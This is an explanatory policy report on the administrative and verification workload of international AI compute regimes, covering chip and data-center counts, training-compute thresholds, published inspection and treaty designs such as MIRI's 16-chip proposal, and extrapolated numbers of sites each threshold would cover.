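# The administrative and verification burden of AI compute regimes that cover many states and firms

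## What is a compute regime, and why does the number of actors it covers matter?

A compute regime is a set of national or international rules that governs artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and data centers used to train and run it. "Compute" means computing power. Parts of such regimes already exist. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, and several governments have written rules that apply only to models trained with very large amounts of compute. More ambitious versions, in which international inspectors would visit data centers and count the chips inside, are still proposals. All of them create work, and the amount depends largely on how many firms, buildings and countries the rules cover.

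### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the large volume of arithmetic needed to train or run an AI model. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Google and Amazon design their own chips, called TPU and Trainium respectively. Developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on one task, and they put clusters in data centers, which supply electricity and cooling. Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that one of the largest sites, an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, would hold a million Trainium2 chips by January 2026.

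Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone who has a copy of those can make another, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, lists four properties that make compute convenient to regulate. A large cluster is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Compute is excludable, because a government can stop someone from getting chips, which it can hardly do with an algorithm. It is quantifiable, so a firm can report it as a number that others can check. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares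 this concentration with that of nuclear technology. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters agree to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

The first of these properties holds much better for big clusters than for small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates that a data center with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Around 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity at the time, and most data center power went to things other than AI. A state that already had the chips could therefore hide 5,000 of them fairly easily. The paper recommends tracking chips from the factory onward and searching for secret buildings only as a supplement.

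Chip counts are also hard to compare because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The usual correction is to convert them to H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to the speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the million Trainium2s at New Carlisle count as about 670,000.

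H100-equivalents are based on specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. According to November 2026 figures on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A regulator who counts only in H100-equivalents will therefore probably underrate newer hardware that is good at running models. The unit is still good enough for counting how many sites and firms fall under a rule, and no alternative is more widely understood.

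### Two kinds of threshold

Every compute regime needs a threshold, a size below which its rules don't apply. Some thresholds apply to hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty whose duties begin at a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so a company could reach the threshold much more easily than a household could.

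Other thresholds apply to a training run, regardless of how many chips the developer uses. They are based on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual steps of arithmetic, used to train the model. In 2024, Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

Total training compute, measured in FLOP, is easy to confuse with hardware speed, measured in FLOP per second. Speed multiplied by time gives the total. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format used as the yardstick in *Article II* of the treaty draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 117 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and longer in practice because real clusters run below their rated speed. MIRI would prohibit any training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s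 at full speed would take two years to reach that limit, which helps explain why MIRI's hardware threshold is so low.

A limit on the number of chips in a building is much easier to verify than a ban on certain training runs. An inspector can check the limit by going in and counting, but checking for a forbidden run requires records of what the chips did over several months. In the scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator logs what its chips do, outsiders verify as much of the log as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. However, a high training threshold affects very few firms. Belfield expected only a handful of companies to be capable of such runs, once or twice a year each.

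### The work, and the units for counting it

A compute regime creates several kinds of task. States and firms have to declare what chips they hold and where. Registration is more detailed and records each chip's owner, location and transfers. Belfield's version begins with a unique ID for every state-of-the-art chip and later adds a documented chain of custody with random audits. Someone also has to carry out inspections. In the simplest form that Scher and Thiergart consider, foreign inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave.

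The remaining task is reporting what firms do, as distinct from declaring what they own. A developer might have to notify its government before a large training run, for example, and hand over the results of safety tests afterward. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a model in which the same run creates work for two firms, because the developer files a notice and the company that rents out the computing power verifies it before granting access.

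Engineers may eventually automate part of this. Servers around the world could, in principle, confirm a chip's location from its responses to their signals, and tamper-proof hardware could provide evidence of what it has been computing. But the UN board reports that expert estimates for hardware verification between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. For now, it makes sense to treat the four tasks as human labor.

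That labor can be measured by counting sites, chips and jurisdictions. Inspection grows mainly with the number of sites, because inspectors have to travel to them. A registry grows with the number of chips and how often they change hands. Each jurisdiction, meaning a territory with its own law and regulator, needs legislation, an office to receive declarations and reports, and an agreement about who may enter which building. Firms add to the work because each files its own papers, and a firm with data centers in four countries may have to file in all four.

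The counts of these units can vary independently. New Carlisle is one site in one jurisdiction, but it would add a million entries to a chip registry. The same capacity split into clusters of 16 H100-equivalents would make up about 42,000 sites. Large sites also vary in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but an inspectorate would have to send a team to each.

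### Why the speed of progress changes the number of actors

How many actors a regime must cover is partly a political choice, but it also depends on how AI develops. The clearest account of the mechanism comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model a developer's money buys a number of operations, at a rate set by the price of hardware, and the operations yield a level of performance, at a rate set by the quality of the algorithms. In symbols,

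p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)),

where i is the investment in dollars, f<sub>h</sub> turns dollars into operations, f<sub>a</sub> turns operations into performance, and p is the result. Both functions improve every year, with two consequences. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it; this is the access effect. And a given sum of money buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead; this is the performance effect. The pair of terms goes back to *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe applied them to training data.

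The access effect is strong. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and that hardware delivers about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar. Together, these cut the cost of training a model of fixed capability almost fourfold each year. If those rates held, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $17 million in three years and little more than $1 million in five. More recently, Martindale (2026) reported in *The price of AI is crashing* that the price of AI is falling faster than Moore's Law, the rule of thumb for how quickly computer chips improve.

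If AI becomes seriously dangerous soon, through a rapid advance by today's leading companies, a regime that covers a few firms in two or three states may be enough, because hardly anyone else could follow at once. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Belfield thought that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies.

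If the danger arrives slowly, the access effect has years to operate. Capabilities that only the leaders could afford come within reach of second-tier firms, then of middling states. A regime then has to bring them in or lower its thresholds to count smaller clusters, and either way it covers more sites. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. They say monitoring the 50 largest data centers could be enough, but they think it more likely that a regime would have to monitor much more over time. Even a fixed hardware threshold will probably cover more sites each year, because the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

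Distributed training, in which separate data centers work on one model, is also a reason for a regime to cover smaller sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart suppose that this might cost 30% more, which a state determined to cheat would willingly pay. A regime that covered only sites with at least 100,000 chips would miss all 20.

The number of actors a compute regime must cover depends on the risk it is meant to address. If the concern is whoever has the best model in the world, the performance effect keeps that group small, and the compute threshold can rise as the frontier advances. Belfield assumes it will rise, so that it keeps affecting only a few systems. If the concern is a fixed capability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because the compute needed for that capability shrinks every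 year. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", a qualification that matters more when the concern is a fixed capability. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, others can use it without training anything, so counting training sites would miss them. Bogaart and colleagues report that one such open model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

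A compute regime does not necessarily need the agreement of every government whose actors it covers. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce a halt without worldwide adoption. That seems right as long as the supply chain stays this narrow, although the coalition would still have to track chips outside its borders.

Fast progress leaves an administrator fewer actors to watch but also less time to build an inspectorate. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute, estimated in March 2025 that AI systems doing AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and might compress ten, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. The international regime for nuclear energy took decades to establish. Fast progress would also speed up the access effect.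 If the three-year compression applied fully to algorithms, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 27-fold in that one year instead of the usual threefold, and the period in which only a few firms matter could be short. Secrecy would slow the access effect somewhat, since leading developers now publish little about their methods.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that slow institutions can be reformed only if the work starts before the rapid phase begins. This applies unevenly to compute regimes, because most of the technical methods that Scher and Thiergart survey need years of research first, while physical inspection could start immediately if inspectors had access. Governments would still have to find and train inspectors and persuade data center owners to let them in.

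## What do the published designs ask inspectors, states and firms to do?

The least demanding published design would have an international agency sample a few racks in the world's largest data centers. The most demanding is a treaty that would require continuous monitoring of every cluster with more than 16 advanced chips. The workload depends mostly on how small a cluster the rules cover and how much of the checking people have to do on site.

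### An agency for the largest clusters

Belfield would begin with the rules that governments already apply to their own AI companies. Cooperation between those governments would then grow into an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In the first three of five phases, which require no inspectorate, government AI safety institutes test the newest models, share their methods, and agree on common standards at international summits.

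In the fourth phase, the agency starts checking compliance, mostly by reading documents. Staff compare what a company has published with what it promised, and check whether it told its government about a new model and gave outside assessors access. New generations of frontier models arrive only every year or two, so there is little to read. If ten companies each started two frontier training runs a year, the upper end of what Belfield expects, regulators would have about 20 notices and risk assessments to review.

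Inspectors would enter only the largest data centers, and only in the fifth phase. They would pick chips or racks at random and look for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment. The sample can be small if tampering is widespread. If an operator has tampered with 5% of the racks, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the required sample is nearly the same for a site with 1,000 racks as for one with 10,000. If the operator has tampered with only one rack in a thousand, inspectors at a very large site would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

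Belfield treats these visits as a long-term goal. The IAEA agreed on its model inspection arrangement in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Companies may also resist. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose its trade secrets.

The agency would have few sites to visit but many countries to assess. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Every country that wanted these imports would need an assessment, even if it had no frontier developer, and a country that failed could ask to be reassessed later. Belfield compares this with a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, which would make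 the international body smaller but leave national regulators to oversee firms and facilities.

### Which checks need people on site?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or unauthorized training. Five need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Two depend on special hardware, namely chips that report their location and chips that report unauthorized use. The remaining three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers.

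These inspections call for different skills. At a data center, inspectors estimate its size and check that the hardware follows the rules. At a factory, they work out how many chips it produces. At an AI developer, they interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code, which takes people who understand machine learning. Wasil and colleagues say that data center inspections will probably reveal unauthorized training only if the chips keep logs of their activity. Without such logs, an inspectorate looking for unauthorized training has to send its scarcer machine learning experts to the developers.

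The other methods create work too, much of it for people outside the inspectorate. Banks would flag large purchases of AI hardware, customs officials would look for unexplained surges in imports, and analysts would go through satellite images. Inspectors can settle many of the resulting suspicions only by visiting. MIRI, for example, suggests that inspectors might need to visit every aluminum smelter, because smelters use about as much power as large data centers and could hide one. Whistleblowing may also require visits, because a government could stop employees from contacting a foreign agency. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person.

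In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and they think a limit of hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical. They divide verification into four questions: whether the operator ran the workloads it declared, whether those workloads comply with the rules, whether the declared clusters did anything else, and whether there are undeclared clusters.

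They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions without the others:

- security features built into the AI chips
- network taps that record data passing between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with personnel
- national intelligence activities

The three technical layers would still need inspectors to examine a random sample of the devices for signs of tampering, and to confirm the location and ownership of a sample of chips from the factory to destruction. Installing the devices would also be a very large job. Small margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every chip, and so millions of devices. One per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. The host country would have work to do as well. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, representatives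 of the inspected country accompany inspectors continuously, so each day of inspection takes up at least a day of the host's time.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because they don't need new technology. The number of interviews depends on the size of the development teams. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in published papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Interviewing each of them once would take 2,070 interviews, not counting the technicians who build and maintain the data centers. Teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, which would mean fewer interviews but also fewer people who might reveal a violation.

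In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that distributed training will lose little efficiency, so rules have to reach small data centers as well as large ones. They propose narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centers, and a separate data center that all sides have verified and that can run tests without exposing anyone's secrets. They judge that states can't verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. If they are right, equipment could eventually replace many inspectors' visits, although people would still have to install it, maintain it and check it for tampering. Until then, a regime covering small sites would have to rely mainly on people.

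### A treaty for every cluster above 16 chips

MIRI's draft agreement, written by Aaron Scher and three colleagues and published in November 2025, proposes an AI compute regime that would cover many states and firms. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, and a new technical body would coordinate verification.

The duties apply to any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed the threshold. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, which fits in one rack, also exceeds it, so a covered site could be one rack in a university.

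Within 120 days, each government has to find all such clusters, bring them into declared facilities, and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. It then has to send a corrected register at least every 90 days, which means data center owners have to take stock about four times a year.

Governments must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, whether across a border or between buildings in the same town. The technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. Broken chips count as working chips until the technical body has arranged to certify their destruction. Large data centers replace failed hardware all the time, so this rule alone would produce steady paperwork and occasional visits.

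The heaviest duty is continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used. The technical body can choose from inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads. MIRI expects inspectors would need ongoing physical access at first, because current chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring. If the available methods can't show that a cluster is following the rules, its owner has to switch it off. Inspectors or approved devices then have to keep confirming that it is off, which may be easier than monitoring a running cluster.

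The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Before such a run, the developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, check that the code uses only approved techniques and then give written permission. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in less than three hours, so a site of that size that trained one such model after another could need eight approvals a day. The technical body may grant exemptions for safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and it would probably have to grant them generously.

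States would also have duties beyond data centers. Inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication through packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Each government would need an agency that keeps in touch with AI researchers and penalizes forbidden research. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. It proposes interviews, checks on where former AI researchers now work, and auditors stationed in some organizations.

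Finally, inspectors can make challenge inspections at short notice when someone suspects a violation. A state must let them in within 24 hours and accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. Across all members, the limit would be 40 a year with two states and 3,820 with 191, the number in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The real number would probably be far lower, because the United States and China must both agree to each inspection. The two countries would also each run an independent verification effort with access to everything the technical body collects, so three organizations might analyze the same register.

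### The timetable and the move to fewer sites

An appendix to the draft sets out the order and deadlines for governments to bring clusters under monitoring. The table combines those deadlines with MIRI's estimates of how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and its view of how hard such clusters are to find.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | How hard to find |
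|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

On the first day, national and international personnel would go to every major data center to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. By day 10, they would have used sales records and interviews to find clusters above 1,000. By day 100, they would be monitoring all clusters above 100, and international inspectors would accompany all major transfers of chips. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take until the second year.

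This schedule assumes that before the treaty takes effect, governments will already be tracking clusters above 1,000 and will have trained staff and installed equipment. Without that preparation, the first two deadlines look unrealistic. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, including the smallest. MIRI describes its numbers as best guesses, and the later date seems more plausible for the small clusters.

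Search methods change as clusters get smaller. Intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents from satellite images, power lines and public reports. Satellites are less reliable for clusters of 1,000 and don't help at 100. Governments then have to rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, offers to buy chips, and sting operations against smugglers. Sales records won't lead them to every chip, since smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, according to MIRI.

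Even after small clusters are discovered, each would need continuous verification. The draft therefore forbids states to keep chips in too many places to monitor feasibly, and the technical body can order them to consolidate further. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay where they are. Clusters below 1,000 have to move into a manageable number of secure facilities, where their owners still own the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

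If the owners of fifty 100-chip clusters consolidate them in one building, inspectors have one site to monitor continuously instead of fifty. But someone has to approve and perhaps supervise fifty moves, most of them in the first months, and the new building may not exist yet. MIRI also favors consolidation because, if a state broke the agreement and rushed to build superintelligence, other states could more easily watch and disable a few large sites than many small ones. MIRI thinks secure remote monitoring could make consolidation unnecessary, but expects the technology to take two to five years to develop, plus time to replace or refit existing chips.

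### Is a 16-chip threshold too low?

Sixteen chips are far too few for the training runs that most proposals target. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would need six years to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, and about 200 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold for extra scrutiny in Belfield's plan. Belfield would mostly leave small-scale computing alone. Baker and colleagues warn that verifying it could intrude on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware, and would require more precise methods. On this view, most of the sites on MIRI's register would be harmless on their own.

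The number makes more sense as part of a calculation. If the rules prohibit training runs larger than C operations, and an unmonitored cluster should need at least a time t to complete one, the largest cluster that can go unmonitored has

N = C / (s × t)

chips, where s is the number of operations per second that one chip achieves in practice. MIRI assumes that an H100 achieves about 10<sup>15</sup>, half its rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. With C at 10<sup>24</sup> and t at two years, or 63 million seconds, N comes to about 16. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the same two years, it would be about 1,600.

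The dispute over the 16-chip threshold is therefore largely about how much training is dangerous. MIRI says nobody knows, and it set its training limit below the level at which it expects danger to leave a margin for better algorithms. A much higher hardware threshold would not work with that limit, because a single unmonitored cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in 12 days.

Cheats could also pool small clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips could reach the prohibited level in about 73 days if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. This would break MIRI's rules, but inspectors would struggle to detect it. Harack and colleagues' assumption about distributed training supports the same concern. A low threshold at least forces cheats to coordinate more sites. MIRI did not set it lower because smaller clusters are even harder to find and because very few individuals own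 more than 16 H100s, so the rule would barely affect hobbyists. It says the threshold might still have to fall to 8.

If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the margin gained by starting at 16 chips instead of 1,000 would be gone in a little less than four years. This is why MIRI combines its threshold with a ban on research into more efficient training. The ban might be harder to enforce than the chip rules, since MIRI concedes that some of the forbidden research might involve only a few people with ordinary computers.

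Whether those years are worth the extra inspection depends on how many clusters have between 16 and 1,000 chips. MIRI expects that most chips are in a few large facilities while most clusters are small, so a lower threshold mainly adds sites to inspect. The extra inspection seems hard to justify for a regime meant only to oversee the most advanced models, but leaving out small clusters would be a serious gap in one meant to halt progress for decades, as MIRI's is.

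### Staff and cost

MIRI specifies deadlines in days and access times in hours, but it doesn't estimate how many inspectors the agreement would need or what they would cost. It says only that the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would pay for the regular budget. The closest it comes to a staffing ratio is noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. MIRI cites this to show that governments already monitor private facilities continuously, and doesn't propose the same number for data centers.

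Belfield's plan for data center inspections gives no headcount or budget, and neither does Wasil and colleagues' summary of their ten methods. Harack and colleagues write in their abstract that some agreements would require "major investments" in verification infrastructure, but they don't give a sum there. Baker and colleagues judged each mechanism partly on cost, and they call the personnel-based methods relatively cheap. They estimate that if existing chips proved too insecure to verify themselves, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their descriptions of the six layers of verification don't specify how many inspectors would be needed.

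## How many chips, sites, firms and countries would the rules cover?

Staffing any of these designs requires an estimate of how much it would cover. In late 2026, roughly 40 million H100-equivalents are in operation worldwide, and five American companies own most of them. The number of sites is much less certain. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably cover about 50 sites, while MIRI's threshold of 16 might cover 35,000 to 120,000 sites.

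### How many chips are there?

The best figures on chip sales come from Epoch AI, which bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. It estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then, assuming that chips go into use three months after they are sold.

Capacity grew by a factor of about 2.6 in the year to November 2026. At that rate, about 52 million would be sold and 42 million running by the end of 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found faster growth, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, which would put the running total at 53 million.

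The total can also be estimated from data centers. Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so all 99 might hold about 17 million H100-equivalents, or somewhat less if the others have older chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered 46% of the world's running capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This implies a world total of about 37 million, with a range of 22 million to 57 million. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI calculates its coverage from its own sales data, but 40 million is a reasonable working figure.

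If the cumulative total sold grew between 2.6 and 3.3 times during 2025, buyers received 12 to 14 million H100-equivalents that year. Sales have been growing about 2.5 times a year, which suggests 30 to 35 million in 2026. Most of the world's AI capacity is therefore less than two years old, and a register compiled in January would be badly out of date by December.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for these sales estimates span a factor of about two. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but they make little difference because sales are growing so fast.

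A chip registry would list physical chips, and there are fewer of those than H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes for Google, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip, according to Epoch AI. If all chips sold in 2026 were that fast, the year's sales would come to about 13 million chips. Earlier chips were slower, perhaps one H100-equivalent each on average, so the total sold since 2022 is probably around 30 million. This rough guess could easily be wrong by a third.

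### Chinese-made chips

The totals include Chinese-made chips, although Huawei is the only Chinese designer among the five that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity Chinese companies rent abroad.

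Customs and production data put China's share higher, at about 10% of the capacity delivered since 2022. These data show where chips end up, which is more useful to an inspectorate than who owns them. China's share of the number of chips is higher still, at about 18%, according to Epoch AI data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The average chip in China therefore has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere, so a registry would need about twice as many entries there for the same amount of computing.

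Weaker chips do not keep Chinese sites below the highest thresholds. Huawei's Horinger site, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, has roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Which sites are publicly known?

Companies have disclosed only a small part of this capacity. OpenAI has published its total power use, but not a list of chips by site. The developer Crusoe reported the number of chips planned for the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, and Elon Musk has posted figures for the two Colossus sites. Epoch AI has to estimate the capacity of most other sites.

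Epoch AI estimates a site's power and chip count largely from its cooling equipment. Its analysts find the site in satellite images, count the cooling units and their fans, and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. They then estimate the power available for computing, and from that the number of chips, based on what the owner was buying at the time. They check the result against building permits and company statements where they can. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. Some mistakes have been larger. A model meant for a different type of cooling equipment once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was impossible for a building of its size.

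More than half of the world's capacity is at sites that are not in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI knows that someone bought the chips, but not where they are. It says that many data centers below 100 megawatts are probably missing, and together they could hold a lot of chips. The database has grown from 13 large American sites in late 2025 to 99 sites a year later.

Older datasets count more clusters but give less detail about each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. A larger successor lists 786, but only 482 have a confirmed location and performance, according to Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*. An inspectorate could start from these lists but couldn't assume they are complete.

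The number of sites also depends partly on how a site is defined. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, but inspectors might have to visit each building separately.

### A few large sites and many small ones

Epoch AI's figures for June 11, 2026 include 25 known sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Together these sites held about 6.8 million, more than a quarter of the capacity then running. Another 14 known sites had between 10,000 and 100,000 each and held 0.9 million in total. There must be many more sites of that size or smaller, but nobody has published a count.

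A Pareto curve is a common way to estimate such numbers. It describes quantities, such as personal wealth, where a few cases hold most of the total and most cases are small. If the largest site has M H100-equivalents, the number of sites with at least x is

N(x) = C (x<sup>−α</sup> − M<sup>−α</sup>),

where α sets how quickly sites become more numerous as they get smaller, and C sets the overall scale. Counting sites all the way down to a single H100-equivalent, the share of the world's capacity in sites of at least x is

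S(x) = (M<sup>1−α</sup> − x<sup>1−α</sup>) / (M<sup>1−α</sup> − 1).

The table uses M = 1.5 million, about the size of Colossus 2, and a world total of 40 million. The main estimates use α = 0.8, which makes C about 618,000. For thresholds well below the largest size, each tenfold cut multiplies the number of sites by about six. The ranges in brackets cover α between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Known sites and their capacity, June 2026 (data) | Sites worldwide, late 2026 (extrapolation) | Share of world capacity covered (extrapolation) |
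|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25 sites, 6.8 million | 55 (41–66) | 44% (31–56%) |
| 10,000 | 39 sites, 7.7 million | 380 (350–380) | 67% (52–79%) |
| 1,000 | No usable data | 2,500 (1,900–2,800) | 82% (68–90%) |
| 100 | No usable data | 16,000 (10,000–22,000) | 91% (81–96%) |
| 16 | No usable data | 67,000 (35,000–117,000) | 95% (90–98%) |

The choice of α matters a great deal. Fitting only the 25 largest known sites gives an α of about 1.2. If that steeper curve continued down to single chips, sites above 100,000 would hold only about 4% of the world's capacity, but Epoch AI has already found far more than that at such sites. With α at 0.8, the curve puts about 18 million H100-equivalents in the 55 largest sites, roughly consistent with the total of about 17 million in the 99 known sites.

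The ranges understate the uncertainty. The estimate for 10,000 looks precise only because the three curves happen to cross near that point. Every count also changes in proportion to the world total, so the estimate for 10,000 would be about 210 sites if that total were 22 million and about 540 if it were 57 million.

The curve probably also overstates the number of small sites. It puts 18% of capacity in sites with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, but companies other than the five largest owners hold only about 29% of the total. If the big five have hardly any sites that small, nearly two-thirds of the other companies' capacity would have to be in small sites, which seems too high. The lower half of each range is therefore more likely for the thresholds of 100 and 16.

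Low thresholds add many sites but little capacity. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents adds about 2,100 sites, averaging 2,800 each. Lowering it from 100 to 16 adds about 52,000 sites, averaging 37 each, and raises coverage by only five percentage points. That last reduction is not worth the extra work if the regime's only purpose is to locate most of the chips.

Coverage matters less if the aim is to stop secret training, since a cheater could spread the training across many smaller sites. On the curve, sites with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents hold about 13 million in total, nine times as many as Colossus 2 holds.

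### Would it be easier to count megawatts?

A government could instead regulate every data center above a certain power capacity, such as 5 megawatts. Power capacity is easier to check from outside, because large data centers need substations, backup generators and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. American owners also need permits for the generators, and many local governments post these online.

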